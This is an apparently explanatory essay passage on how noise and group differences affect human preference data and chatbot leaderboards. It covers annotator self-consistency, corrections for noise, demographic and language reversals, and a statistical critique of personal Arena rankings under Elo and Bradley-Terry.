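Inconsistent judgments may not cancel out in the average. In PluriHarms, where people rate how harmful a prompt is from 0 to 100, Ghafouri and colleagues found that the less consistent half of the annotators gave scores 13 points lower on average than the more consistent half. Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority's verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of the link between inconsistency and lower scores may come from the scale itself, because someone who scores nearly everything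 close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. But if careless or undecided people lean in one direction, collecting more of their votes won't remove the bias.

None of these repeat tests also reports how often different people agreed on the same items, which is needed to separate noise from taste. Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2023), in *Consistency is Key*, measured both how consistent people were with themselves and how often they agreed with each other. They gave 16 annotators 50 short texts for each of four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive, and gave them the same texts again two weeks later. Earlier annotators had disagreed a lot about these texts.

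Different people gave the same label 66.7% of the time, and the same person repeated their label 74.2% of the time. Every annotator's consistency was between 67.5% and 81.5%, so a few careless people do not explain the result. For offensive language, which had only two labels, different people agreed 68.3% of the time and the same person repeated their label 74.4% of the time.

This gives a score of only 0.12 for offensive language on Saravanan and colleagues' measure of persistent disagreement. A 60-40 split caused entirely by differences in taste would score 0.96. Differences in people's stable views therefore explained little of the disagreement about these texts. Annotators were almost as likely to disagree with their own earlier label as with another annotator's.

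This was a small study, and labelling messages is a different task from choosing between two chatbot answers. But its last step is directly relevant to Zhang and colleagues' taxonomy. Two researchers read the disputed texts and marked each as subjective, ambiguous or straightforward. They often disagreed, and their final labels did not predict which texts people would judge consistently. So a plausible explanation for a disagreement may be a poor predictor of whether the same people would disagree again.

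Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported how consistently annotators repeated their own judgments. In many of those, annotators gave both judgments in the same session, so they may simply have remembered the first.

### Separating stable preferences from noise

With some repeat judgments, researchers can estimate how a group would split if everyone gave their usual verdict. Gordon, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *The Disagreement Deconvolution*, developed a method for this to test programs that detect toxic comments. They wanted to find each person's "primary label", the one they would choose most often if they judged the same item many times, attentively and with no memory of earlier choices.

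The method first estimates f, the chance that a single judgment differs from the person's primary label. With two possible labels, a person contradicts themselves when exactly one of two judgments is a departure from their usual choice. If r is the rate at which people contradict themselves, then

r = 2f(1 - f), so f = (1 - √(1 - 2r))/2

Suppose a share p of annotators choose a label, and q is the share for whom it is the primary label. The observed votes for the label come from its real supporters who did not slip and its opponents who did, so p = q(1 - f) + (1 - q)f. Solving for q gives

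q = (p - f)/(1 - 2f)

If f is larger than the minority's share of the votes, the majority's q would go above 1, so the method treats the group as unanimous.

Gordon and colleagues applied this to 1.8 million online comments, using about 100,000 repeat judgments. Hardly anyone had judged the same comment many times, so the researchers grouped comments with similar splits among annotators and calculated one f for each group. When 55% to 60% of annotators called a comment toxic, people contradicted themselves 29.1% of the time, which gives an f of 17.6%. For a comment with a 60-40 split, the formula then gives about 65-35.

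Most of the disagreement remained after the correction. When the majority called a comment toxic, 71% of individual labels agreed before the correction and 77% after. For ratings of adult content on web pages, average agreement with the majority rose only from 79.1% to 79.5%.

This is compatible with Abercrombie and colleagues' finding that people disagreed with themselves nearly as much as with one another, because the two studies measure different things. A pair of votes can be very noisy even when the measured size of the minority is roughly right. With a 60-40 split, two strangers disagree 48% of the time. If people contradict themselves 29% of the time, well over half of that disagreement would occur even between two judgments by one person. Correcting for this noise shrinks the minority only from 40% to 35%, because supporters of both labels sometimes choose the other one by mistake,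 and most of these mistakes cancel out.

Noise has a much larger effect when the observed split is lopsided. The table applies the formula with f at 12%, the average in the toxicity data, and at 20%, which follows from the 68.0% repeat rate in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* if every failure to repeat was a reversal.

| Observed split | Stable split if f = 12% | Stable split if f = 20% |
|---|---|---|
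| 50-50 | 50-50 | 50-50 |
| 60-40 | 63-37 | 67-33 |
| 70-30 | 76-24 | 83-17 |
| 80-20 | 89-11 | 100-0 |

If f, the chance that someone picks against their usual preference, is 20%, an 80-20 split could come entirely from people who usually prefer the same answer. Four such people would disagree on 59% of pairs. That is more than the 39% of MultiPref pairs that Zhang and colleagues count as diverging, although the comparison isn't exact, because MultiPref has ties and they exclude splits with only slight preferences. The 73.9% repeat rate for "much better" judgments gives an f of about 15%, and the four would then disagree on 49% of pairs.

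So the 39% alone doesn't show that people have different tastes. The pairs with significant preferences on both sides are better evidence, since people seem to repeat strong preferences more often, but some of those will be noise too. But we can't infer from ten people judging answers about themselves that MultiPref's annotators were equally inconsistent. Repeat judgments from those annotators would show how much of their disagreement was stable.

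The same correction can be applied to a leaderboard, with care. A model wins 36% of decided votes against one rated 100 points higher. If f were 20% for every vote, people would have a stable preference for the lower-rated model's answer in about 27% of those comparisons. The 36% would then overstate how often people prefer the lower-rated model's answer, but 27% is still a substantial minority. It would include both differences in taste and prompts that the lower-rated model answers better.

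Gordon and colleagues tested their method on cases where annotators had judged the same comment at least three times, using each annotator's most frequent label as a stand-in for the primary one. Starting from one label per person, the correction brought the measured accuracy 27% closer to the figure from the most frequent labels, a real but modest improvement. The formula also treats someone who would choose A 51 times out of 100 the same as someone who would always choose A. Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that the first person might be content with either verdict. A preference that weak would hardly be worth acting on when choosing a language model.

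### Judging someone else's prompt

Annotators in MultiPref and HelpSteer2 mostly judged answers to other people's prompts, while Arena's voters judge answers to their own. This could bias the figures in either direction.

Annotators have to guess what the person who wrote the prompt wanted. Someone who asks a model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server knows whether they want a joke or a working imitation, but two annotators may guess differently. An unclear task was a factor in about a fifth of the diverging preferences that Zhang and colleagues coded, and much of that disagreement would disappear if the annotators could ask whoever wrote the prompt. Annotators may also be less careful with an answer they have no use for. Both effects would make annotators disagree more than two users who wanted the same thing.

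However, annotators may also agree with each other more than users would. A doctor and a patient who ask about the same drug may want very different answers. Two paid annotators have neither need, and may both judge the answers by general standards such as clarity and completeness. Datasets like MultiPref probably overstate confusion about what a prompt means and understate disagreement that comes from people's own purposes. The overall effect on the 39% and 24% is unknown.

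Participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* judged answers to their own questions and still changed their minds about a third of the time, so having people judge answers to their own questions does not remove the noise. Their pairs were unusual because the answers differed in how much they used personal information, and people may have mixed feelings about that use.

Arena could measure its own noise with little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend adding a small number of repeated items to preference datasets, and Arena could do this by showing returning voters a pair of answers they had judged some weeks earlier. It would have to use pairs whose models it had not yet revealed, or wait long enough for people to forget the names, because someone who remembers that answer B came from a famous model may let the name influence their second vote.

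## Groups of users who prefer the lower-ranked model

If some disagreement between users about answers is stable, it may correlate with age, language or profession. A pooled leaderboard could then rank two models in the wrong order for a group of users.

Suppose 70% of voters choose model A over model B 60% of the time, and the other 30% choose A only 30% of the time. A's pooled win rate is 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.51, so the leaderboard ranks A above B. This is a subgroup reversal, because the smaller group prefers B although the pooled votes favour A.

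A leads B by only 7 points on Arena's scale. A would lead by 70 points if only the larger group voted, and trail by 147 if only the smaller group did. If everyone uses A, they get the answer they prefer 51% of the time. If the smaller group switches to B, its members get the answer they prefer 70% of the time instead of 30%, and the rate across all users rises to 63%.

### A model that does better in every group and still ranks lower

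In a subgroup reversal, the pooled order is right for at least one group, unlike in a Simpson's reversal, where A does better than B within every group but the pooled figures favour B. According to *Simpson's Bias in NLP Training* (2021), C. R. Blyth was the first to call this Simpson's paradox, in 1972.

It can happen when voters compare A and B with a third model, C, instead of with each other.

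| Comparison | Win rate in group X | Win rate in group Y | Share of votes from X | Pooled win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against C | 90% | 30% | 20% | 42% |
| B against C | 85% | 25% | 80% | 73% |

A's win rate against C is 5 percentage points higher than B's in both groups. But most of A's votes come from group Y, which likes C, and most of B's come from group X, which doesn't. If each model got half its votes from each group, A would win 60% against C and B would win 55%.

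The Bradley-Terry model doesn't prevent this. When fitted to the pooled votes in the table, it predicts that B would beat A 79% of the time. When fitted to each group separately, it predicts that A would beat B 61% of the time in group X and 56% in group Y.

Direct votes between A and B can't produce a Simpson's reversal. A's pooled win rate against B is the average of its win rates in each group, weighted by the number of votes the group casts. If A wins more than half the votes in every group, its average is also above half, whatever the weights. A reversal can occur when A and B are compared through their win rates against C, because each model has its own average and the groups can be weighted differently in each.

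Models that are on Arena at the same time should have much the same mix of voters, because Arena's operators have no reason to show one of them to a particular group. A model added a year later may have a different mix. Direct votes between the earlier and later models would avoid this problem, but some pairs have very few.

### Age, politics and ethnicity in HUMAINE

Arena's public data don't include voters' ages or backgrounds. Prolific, which recruits paid research participants, collected this information in a project called HUMAINE. *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026) describes how 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom compared 28 language models.

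The researchers recruited people in 22 strata, made up of three age bands and four ethnic groups in each country, plus three political affiliations in the US and five in the UK. Participants chose their own topic, and two anonymous models answered each message side by side. After at least three turns (the median was six), participants picked an overall winner or called a tie, then did the same for four qualities, such as communication style. Another language model checked for lazy or repetitive messages, and the researchers removed participants who got three warnings, less than 1.6% of the sample.

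To analyse the votes, Petrova and colleagues extend the Bradley-Terry model. Each language model *i* has a strength θ_i that applies to everyone, plus an adjustment u_i for each age, ethnic and political group. For a given participant, D_i is the sum of model *i*'s three adjustments. The advantage of model *i* over model *j* is then

η = (θ_i - θ_j) + (D_i - D_j)/√3

The chances of a win for *i*, a tie, and a win for *j* are proportional to e^η, ν, and e^(-η), where ν sets how common ties are.

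The model is hierarchical, meaning it estimates from the votes how much groups generally differ and uses this to pull each group's adjustments towards zero, so a few odd votes from one group have little effect. The researchers then weight the groups by their share of the census population. Estimating each group's preferences before averaging also protects against a Simpson's reversal along these three lines. This protection is needed because HUMAINE chose pairs separately in each stratum, so an AI model could face different opponents in different groups.

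Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first overall, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age made the most difference to how the other models ranked. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups.

Magistral Medium, a model from the French company Mistral, is the clearest example. Among people aged 18 to 34, it ranked first in the US and second in the UK, but among people aged 55 and over, it ranked fifth in the US and tenth in the UK. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first with the older group in both countries. Young Americans therefore ranked Magistral above the overall winner, which is a subgroup reversal if the estimates are right. One possible reason is that young people care more about how smoothly a model handles a conversation, where Magistral ranked second, than about how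 well it performs the task, where it ranked seventh.

Magistral ranks lower among older users in two separate countries, which makes chance a less likely explanation. The average shifts in rank are harder to interpret, because Petrova and colleagues don't report how far ranks would move if all groups had the same preferences. Each stratum had 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons, or about 160 for a typical model. If the models' true win rates were evenly spread from 30% to 70%, models next to each other in rank would be 1.5 percentage points apart, but a win rate based on 160 comparisons has a standard error of about 4 points. Ranking models directly by those measured win rates would move the average model about two places by chance.

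The hierarchical model should reduce these accidental shifts. But it pulls the groups' estimates together less strongly when they differ more, so the 2.8-place shift for age may include more noise than the 1.3-place shift for ethnicity. Still, the strata had similar numbers of comparisons, and sampling error alone probably doesn't explain why the shift for age is about twice as large as the other two. The evidence that age matters is therefore stronger than the evidence for politics or ethnicity.

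A change in rank also doesn't show how much anyone would lose by following the pooled order. Petrova and colleagues could not statistically separate many of the lower-ranked models, so a model could drop several places while its win rate barely changed. GPT-4.1 classified 92.6% of conversations as achieving their purpose, based on the transcripts. Older people also had slightly weaker preferences, calling 12.5% of comparisons a tie, compared with 9.7% for the youngest group.

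The models date from 2025 or earlier, so their ranks are of little use to someone choosing a model now. All three researchers work at Prolific, which sells access to participants of known age and background, and the company therefore has an interest in showing that such samples matter. The researchers have released the data, so others can check the result.

### Reversals between languages on Arena

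Arena's 2025 release contains about 136,000 votes on 53 models and records the language of each prompt. Khalaf, Wang and colleagues (2026) used these language labels in *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* to look for groups that disagree. They kept 23 models and the four most common languages, which left 37,109 votes, 71% of them in English.

For each of the five most contested pairs of models, two language groups drawn at random, in proportion to their votes, had a 42% to 47% chance of preferring opposite models.

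| Preferred in English | Votes in English | Preferred in other languages | Votes in those languages | Reversal rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 54 | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 32 | 46.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 64 | Llama 4 Maverick | 34 | 45.3% |
| Mistral Medium | 127 | Llama 4 Maverick | 63 | 44.3% |
| o4 Mini | 115 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 49 | 41.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 64, plus 8 in Russian | Qwen3 30B | 30 | 41.5% |

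In the first four rows, the other languages are Chinese, Polish and Russian. In the last, Russian sides with English.

Each of these rates equals twice the product of the two sides' shares of the votes. For Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash, English has 63% of the votes and the other languages have 37%, so the rate is 2 × 0.63 × 0.37, or 47%. The rate can't go above 50%. It also ignores how strongly each side leans, so a language that prefers a model by one vote counts the same as one that prefers it unanimously. A rate of 47% therefore does not mean that 47% of voters disagree with the pooled order.

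The numbers of votes are also tiny. The comparison between Opus 4 and Gemini 2.0 Flash has only 5 votes in Chinese, 10 in Russian and 17 in Polish. If 55% of people in every language preferred Opus 4, a majority of five Chinese votes would still favour Gemini 41% of the time. Separating a 55% preference from an even split by two standard errors would take about 400 votes in one language.

Chance alone could produce a table like this one. If two models are equally preferred in every language, each language's few votes will lean at random. The other three languages will then all lean against English about one time in eight. The 23 models make 253 pairs. If 40 of these were evenly matched, about five would show the pattern in the first four rows even with no difference between languages. The English results could also be due to chance. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the strongest model on the pooled votes,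 yet English voters preferred o4 Mini to it. A model that wins 55% of votes in the long run will fail to win a majority of 115 votes about 14% of the time.

Khalaf and colleagues provide better evidence by testing on votes they had set aside. They used 80% of the votes to choose a mix of models designed to do well in every language. On the other 20%, this mix did better in the worst-served language than the choice based on pooled votes. Purely random differences between languages would not usually carry over to new votes. However, using several models also limits the damage from a bad pick, so differences between languages may not explain all of the improvement.

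If the differences are real, they may reflect the models' abilities rather than users' tastes. A model may write worse Polish than English, and everyone who reads both languages might agree that it does. Someone who writes in both would then do best to switch models when they switch languages. Whatever the cause, a good Polish ranking would suit someone who writes only in Polish better than the pooled one.

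### Who votes elsewhere

Scale AI, a company that hires people to label data, runs a rival leaderboard called SEAL Showdown. Its voters are contributors who get free access to leading models through the company's chat application. They aren't paid to vote, according to Bloomberg's *Scale Unveils New AI Model Leaderboard System to Rival LMArena* (2025). At launch, Scale AI offered leaderboards by country, education, age and language, and promised one by profession.

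Showdown's users are far from representative of the public. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) gives their median age as 31. Only 7.4% are 55 or older, and 88.6% are college graduates. About a third live in Asia, a quarter in North America and a fifth in Europe. If preferences differ by age as much as HUMAINE suggests, Showdown's pooled ranking mostly reflects younger people's preferences.

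The technical report ranks models only on the pooled votes, and a reliable ranking for a small group would need many more votes. The top model, GPT-5 Chat, had a margin of error of about 8 points either way. If people over 55 vote as often as everyone else, a ranking based on their votes alone would have margins nearly four times as wide, or about 30 points either way. The top seven models were only 53 points apart, so much of their order among older users would be uncertain.

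Showdown could also produce a Simpson's reversal, because one of the two models in each comparison is the one the person was already using. If lawyers tend to use a particular model, they will cast an unusually large share of the votes on it. Scale AI corrects for any general advantage of being the current model, but not for differences in who uses each model.

#### Do professions prefer different models?

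*How Profession Shapes LLM Usage* (Gu, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) uses 108,176 Showdown comparisons to test whether people's professions affect their votes. The researchers sorted users into 12 categories by the most recent job title on their résumés, then compared how well a statistical model fit the votes with and without information about profession.

The likelihood ratio, which measures the larger model's improvement, would be about 209 if profession made no difference, because the larger model has 209 extra parameters that can fit noise. The actual ratio was 393, or 305 after accounting for the topic of the prompt. Chance would produce a ratio at least as large as either in fewer than one in a thousand tests.

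Broad topics therefore explain about half of the apparent effect, since the excess over 209 falls from 184 to 96. The remaining effect is statistically clear but small. Across 108,176 votes, an excess of 184 is roughly what we would see if profession typically changed a model's chance of winning by 2 percentage points. After accounting for topic, the change is about 1.5 points. These figures are averages over all professions and models, and some could differ by a lot more.

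The test also seems to treat votes as independent, although one person's votes are likely to be similar. A profession with few voters could look unusual because of who happened to join. A few very active people are probably not the cause, because users with fewer than 20 votes cast 95.3% of all votes.

Gu and colleagues looked more closely at 32,535 comparisons on coding tasks and found that software engineers scored all four versions of Anthropic's Claude 4.5 models higher than other people did. Engineers may value different things in an answer, but they also ask different questions about the same topic. Technology professionals wrote 30% of all technology prompts and 50% of those about running large systems of software containers. The gap is wider in medicine. Healthcare professionals wrote 11% of health prompts, but 24% of those about treating severe psychiatric disorders and under 3%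 of those about sleep and fatigue.

Two questions aren't comparable just because both are labelled "health", so the votes can't show whether doctors prefer a model because of their taste or because of what they ask. A doctor can use a ranking made by doctors without knowing which explanation is right, provided that their questions resemble other doctors' questions. They have no particular reason to trust that ranking when they ask for a holiday itinerary.

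#### A public arena without user profiles

The French government runs its own arena, compar:IA, where anyone can compare two anonymous models without creating an account. It had collected more than 250,000 votes by February 2026, according to Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues (2026), in *compar:IA*. About 89% of its data are in French, compared with 1.5% of an earlier public collection of conversations from the founders of Arena. People who write in French can use its leaderboard as a ranking for their language group.

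The site can't show whether groups within France disagree, because it collects no information about age, profession or education. Termignon and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether a particular part of the public drives a difference between models. They also think users are unusually interested in AI. Schools and universities use the site heavily, and science and education account for 32% of prompts. If the site's ranking differed from Arena's, the reason could be the language, the students or the questions they ask.

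#### What PRISM adds

PRISM, the dataset in which Ghafouri and colleagues found that people scored the same answer differently, links each score to a detailed profile of the person who gave it. Preference data doesn't usually include this kind of information about annotators, according to *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026). PRISM covers 1,500 people from 75 countries and 8,011 conversations with 21 models, and includes samples that match the census in the UK and the US (*The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, 2024).

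This makes PRISM a better source than Arena for studying who prefers what, but it is still limited for ranking models by group. It averages only 20 people per country across 75 countries, and probably has far fewer in most countries outside the UK and the US. In groups that small, the inconsistent scoring that Ghafouri and colleagues found could by itself produce different averages. PRISM's creators also chose to focus on controversial and value-laden subjects, where they expected people to disagree. Groups may differ more on those subjects than on practical tasks such as fixing a spreadsheet.

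### How much a group explains about its members

Even a large and reliable difference between groups leaves most individual choices unexplained. In the example at the start of this section, one group chose A 60% of the time and the other 30%, but the difference between the groups accounts for less than 8% of the variance in votes. The rest is variation within the groups, which could come from differences in taste, differences in task, or noise.

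How useful a group's ranking is depends heavily on why votes within the group differ. If every vote reflects a fixed taste, 30% of the smaller group always prefer A, and their group's ranking would point them to the wrong model. Choosing a model for each group would then give people the answer they prefer 63% of the time, compared with 51% for the pooled ranking and 100% for choosing a model for each person. If the variation within each group is all noise, no method can do better than 63%.

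The group figures are the same in both cases, and Arena's early data have too few votes per person to distinguish the two cases. Other people's votes may not make up for the missing votes because, as Aiyer and Shao point out, one user's votes don't necessarily help predict another's preferences.

Narrower groups might describe people better. HUMAINE's statistical model assumes that the effects of age, ethnicity and politics add up, so a young Republican differs from the average by the usual amount for a young person plus the usual amount for a Republican. Petrova and colleagues checked this assumption on tie rates. It held well for age and politics in the US, where combinations of the two explained only 7% of the variation between groups. For politics and ethnicity in the UK, combinations explained 50%, although some of those groups were very small, such as Black supporters of Reform UK,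 who provided only 26 comparisons.

The check covers how often people call a tie, not which model they prefer. Checking preferences in the same detail would take much more data. When Petrova and colleagues divided people by age, ethnicity and politics at once, the median group had 105 comparisons, too few to cover the 378 possible pairs of 28 models.

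## Single users' rankings compared with the pooled ranking

Anyone who votes often enough produces a personal ranking of the models, based on their votes alone. If that ranking is very different from the pooled one, the leaderboard is a poor guide for them.

*Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) compared the personal rankings of 115 Arena voters with the pooled ranking. Most bore little resemblance to it, and the researchers concluded that a single leaderboard is "actively misleading" for choosing a model. But a ranking of 20 models based on a few dozen votes is bound to be noisy, and the study doesn't test how much of the mismatch could be due to noise.

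### The voters and their rankings

The study uses Arena's 2023 data release, which labels its voters. The release has about 33,000 conversations from April to June 2023, each with a vote between two of 20 models, according to LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Conversation Dataset Release* (2023). Its 13,383 voters cast an average of about 2.5 votes each. Gârbacea and colleagues kept the 115 who cast at least 25.

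These 115 voters wrote an average of 59 different prompts each, and one of them wrote 380. If they voted once per prompt, less than 1% of the voters cast about a fifth of the votes. Some of the 115 may each be several people. In the same announcement, LMSYS counted its visitors by IP address, and if it also identified voters that way, colleagues who shared an office connection would appear as one voter.

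Gârbacea and colleagues ranked the models for each person twice, once with Elo and once with the Bradley-Terry model. In their version of Elo, every model starts at 1000 points. When two models with equal ratings are compared, the winner gains 16 points and the loser drops 16. Both ratings change by more when a lower-rated model wins. The researchers then left out any model the person had never voted on and compared the order of the rest with the pooled order.

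They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 if two lists have the same order, -1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. For *m* models without ties, it is

ρ = 1 - 6Σd²/(m(m² - 1))

where d is the difference between a model's places in the two lists. If one list has the order A, B, C, D and the other has B, A, C, D, two models are one place off, so Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 - 12/60 = 0.8.

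| Correlation with the pooled ranking | Elo | Bradley-Terry |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.43 | 0.04 |
| Median | 0.44 | 0.01 |
| Standard deviation | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Lowest | -0.32 | -0.55 |
| Highest | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Share of voters below 0.5 | 70% | 94% |

When a personal ranking has a correlation of 0.43 with the pooled ranking, the two put a randomly chosen pair of models in the same order roughly 65% of the time. At a correlation of 0.04, they agree roughly 51% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance.

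Under Bradley-Terry, 66 of the 115 voters (57%) had a correlation below 0.1. Gârbacea and colleagues trust this result more than the Elo one, and suggest that people may differ even more than the Elo figures imply. Other researchers have begun to cite these numbers. *SlopBench* (2026), a test of how repetitive AI writing is, cites the 0.04 and the 57% as evidence that human rankings depend on who votes, though it also mentions the 0.43.

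### What identical voters would have produced

Even if all 115 voters had the same tastes and the pooled ranking described those tastes perfectly, their personal rankings would still differ from it. Each person cast only a few votes on each model, and a good model can lose a few comparisons by chance.

Gârbacea and colleagues don't estimate how large this effect would be. The following rough calculation, which is not from their paper, gives an idea of the size.

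A model's measured strength is its true strength plus an error. Let s be the standard deviation of the true strengths across models, on the Bradley-Terry scale. If a model has *n* votes in fairly even contests, the error in its strength has a variance of about 4/n. The correlation between measured and true strengths is then

expected correlation = √(s²/(s² + 4/n))

We can calculate s from the leaderboard for the same period. LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023) gives ratings for 20 models, from 1227 for GPT-4 to 826 for LLaMA-13B. The ratings have a standard deviation of 110 points. Dividing by 174 converts this to the Bradley-Terry scale and gives an s of 0.63.

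Each vote involves two models, so 25 votes among 20 models give each model an average of 2.5 votes. The error variance is then 4/2.5 = 1.6, four times the variance of the true strengths (0.40). The last column gives the result as a Spearman correlation, which is slightly lower if strengths and errors follow a bell curve.

| Votes cast by one person | Votes per model | Expected correlation | As a rank correlation |
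|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.5 | 0.45 | 0.43 |
| 40 | 4 | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| 59 | 5.9 | 0.61 | 0.59 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| 380 | 38 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

If everyone had identical tastes, each person's ranking would have a correlation with the pooled ranking of about 0.43 after 25 votes and 0.59 after 59. The Elo average of 0.43 is at the bottom of this range, but most of the 115 people probably cast fewer than 59 votes, because a few very active people pull up the average. The Elo result is therefore close to what noise alone would produce, and a correlation far below 1 is not evidence that people disagree with the leaderboard.

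Gârbacea and colleagues report a 95% interval of 0.39 to 0.48 for the average Elo correlation. This interval only covers how much the average would change with a different sample of voters. Noise lowers the expected correlation for every voter, so adding more people with equally few votes would narrow the interval without correcting the underestimate.

Several things could shift the expected figures. Lopsided matchups carry less information than even ones, which would lower the figures. Ties would raise them somewhat, because a score of one half varies less than a win or a loss. Arena was also adding models during those months, so some people will have chosen among fewer than 20 models and cast more votes on each.

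The calculation doesn't show that the voters had identical tastes, either, because an average of 0.43 is compatible with both complete agreement and very large differences, depending on how many votes people cast. If everyone had cast 25 votes, noise alone could explain it. If everyone had cast 59, noise alone would give 0.59. Differences between people could lower that to 0.43 if each model's strength varied from person to person with a standard deviation of about 0.95, which is more than the 0.63 by which the models themselves differ.

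Any real differences between users' rankings could also come from what they use the models for rather than from their tastes, since a programmer mostly judges models on code and a novelist mostly judges them on fiction.

Personal rankings would be even noisier on a leaderboard whose models had closer ratings. If the ratings were half as spread out as in 2023 and all users had identical tastes, a ranking based on one user's 59 votes would have an expected correlation of only 0.36 with the pooled ranking.

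### Why the same votes gave 0.43 and 0.04

Differences in taste can't explain the gap between the two methods, because both used the same votes. If those votes had been unrelated to the pooled order, the Elo correlations would have averaged about 0 as well. They were clearly positive, and the probability of that happening by chance was less than 1 in 10^19. The votes therefore contained information about the pooled order, but the Bradley-Terry rankings lost nearly all of it.

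Gârbacea and colleagues suggest instead that Elo averages away individual preferences and so smooths each person's ranking towards the aggregate. But each person's Elo ratings come only from their own votes, so nothing in the method pulls them towards the order that other people prefer. With few votes, the ratings all stay close to 1000, and therefore close to each other.

When Arena switched from Elo to Bradley-Terry in 2023, LMSYS found that the two methods ranked the models almost identically on the pooled votes. So something must go wrong when the Bradley-Terry calculation uses only one person's votes.

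#### Models that never lose

A likely cause, though nobody has confirmed it, is that Bradley-Terry can give infinite scores. If a model has won every comparison, raising its score always makes the recorded votes more probable, so its best-fitting score is infinity. A model that has lost every comparison gets minus infinity.

*Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (Bong and Rinaldo, 2021) gives the exact condition for finite scores, which L. R. Ford proved in 1957. Whenever the models are divided into two groups, some model in each group must have beaten some model in the other. A single undefeated model breaks this condition, because when it forms one group by itself, no model in the other group has beaten it.

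Many models have no wins or no losses in one person's votes, which doesn't happen when tens of thousands of votes are pooled. If all 20 models were equally good and there were no ties, about 45% of the models that a person with 25 votes had tried would have no wins or no losses by chance. With 59 votes, the figure would fall to 10%, but nearly nine in ten people would still have at least one such model. Ties make this less common because they count as half a win and half a loss.

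Bradley-Terry can severely distort a person's ranking when a model has few comparisons. Suppose GPT-4 has won nine of ten comparisons for one person, while a weak model has appeared once and happened to win. Bradley-Terry puts the weak model first, with an infinite score. Under Elo, the weak model gains only about 16 points from its win, and GPT-4 is well ahead.

In practice, a computer raises an undefeated model's score step by step rather than returning infinity. It stops when further steps make little difference, so the order of several undefeated models can depend on where it stops. The stopping rule has a tiny effect even on the pooled leaderboard. In *Diference in Elo between HF Leaderboard and Colab Notebook*, eduagarcia pointed out a small mismatch between Arena's published scores and its public code, which the maintainers traced to the stopping rule. A stricter rule moved Claude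 3 Opus from 1254.64 points to 1254.40, based on 511,252 votes. The rule could matter much more when there are only 25 votes and no finite solution.

Statisticians often prevent infinite scores by adding a penalty for extreme ones. The maintainers' reply shows that Arena's calculation had no penalty, which makes sense for a leaderboard with half a million votes. Gârbacea and colleagues say they used Arena's public code. If their version also had no penalty, many of their personal rankings must have included unbounded scores.

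Putting undefeated models at the top may not fully explain why the correlation with the pooled ranking falls to 0.04. An undefeated model is still more likely to be good than bad, so this ordering should leave some positive correlation.

#### Votes that the code leaves out

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (2024), a tutorial, reproduces a version of Arena's code that might contain such a problem. The code makes separate tables of wins for the model shown as A and the model shown as B, adds them, and skips any pair of models with a missing entry. A pair is therefore included only if each model has both won and lost at least once in each position, which requires at least four decided votes.

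This makes no difference on the pooled data, where every model has hundreds of votes. But someone with 25 votes averages only 2.5 per model, so the code would discard most of their votes. For some people it would leave no votes to calculate with, which suggests that Gârbacea and colleagues either adapted this version or used another.

Whatever its cause, the 57% figure is weak evidence about people's tastes. Random orderings of 20 models have an average correlation of 0 with the pooled ranking and a standard deviation of 0.23. The Bradley-Terry results are similar, with an average of 0.04 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Among 115 random orderings, the lowest correlation would typically be below -0.5. The personal ranking of the voter at -0.55 could therefore easily be mostly noise, although Gârbacea and colleagues would describe that voter as misled by the pooled ranking.

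### Tests that could settle it

The most direct test is to simulate voters with identical tastes. A researcher could keep the pairs of models each person compared and replace each vote with a random one drawn from the pooled win probability for that pair. The same code would then calculate both personal rankings and compare them with the pooled ranking. If the simulated voters also average about 0.43 under Elo and 0.04 under Bradley-Terry, the published results are no evidence of different tastes. If the simulated figures are clearly higher, the difference suggests that people's tastes do vary. The data are public, and the simulation would take little computing time.

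Another test is split-half reliability. Researchers randomly split each person's votes in half, rank the models from each half, and check how well the two rankings match. They also compare halves from different people. If everyone has the same tastes, one person's two halves should match no better than halves from two different people.

By the same rough formula, the two possibilities should be easy to distinguish. Suppose everyone casts 59 votes. If tastes are identical, any two halves would have a correlation of about 0.23, whether they come from one person or two. If tastes differ enough for noise and taste together to produce the Elo average, two halves from the same person would have a correlation of about 0.49, and halves from strangers about 0.15. The truth is probably somewhere in between, and the test could give a reasonable estimate of where with 115 people.

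Gârbacea and colleagues could also check whether people with more votes have higher correlations. If noise is the main cause, someone with 380 votes should be near 0.88. If people have different preferences, the correlation should level off well below that.

None of these tests separates a person's taste from their choice of tasks, which would require different people to judge the same answers.

### Predicting a ranking from someone's prompts

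Gârbacea and colleagues tried to predict each person's ratings of the 20 models from the topics and writing style of that person's prompts. This second kind of evidence could count against the noise explanation, because no description of a person could predict ratings that were pure noise.

The researchers described each person with 778 numbers. Ten gave the mix of topics the person asked about, such as history or programming, and 768 described writing style, such as whether the person used complete sentences or a blunt tone. They trained neural networks on 97 of the 115 people and measured the prediction error on the other 18. As a baseline, they predicted the average ratings for everyone.

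| Ratings to predict | Error of the baseline | Error using topic and style | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elo | 0.688 | 0.450 | 35% |
| Bradley-Terry | 0.510 | 0.450 | 12% |

The errors are average distances from the person's actual ratings, in standard deviations.

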